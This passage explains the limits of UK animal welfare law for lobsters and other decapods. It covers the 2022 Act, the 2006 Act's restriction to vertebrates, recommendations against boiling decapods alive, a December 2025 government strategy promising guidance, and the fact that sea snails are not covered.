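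The 2022 Act does not regulate how restaurants kill lobsters. The main cruelty law for England and Wales, the Animal Welfare Act 2006, covers vertebrates. Ministers can extend it to invertebrates if scientific evidence satisfies them that the animals can feel pain or suffer, but the 2022 Act did not itself extend it. The 2021 review had also recommended a ban on boiling decapods alive without effective stunning where a more humane method is available. Birch repeated the point in 2024, arguing that it is proportionate to ban methods that needlessly prolong a candidate's suffering as it dies.

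In its December 2025 animal welfare strategy for England, the government promised guidance on which ways of killing decapods meet existing legal requirements, and said that boiling them alive is not acceptable. Guidance can change what kitchens and processors do, but it interprets the law and does not create a new offence.

Neither Act covers the sea snail. Ministers can extend the 2022 Act's duty to other invertebrates, including snails, by regulation, without a new Act of Parliament.
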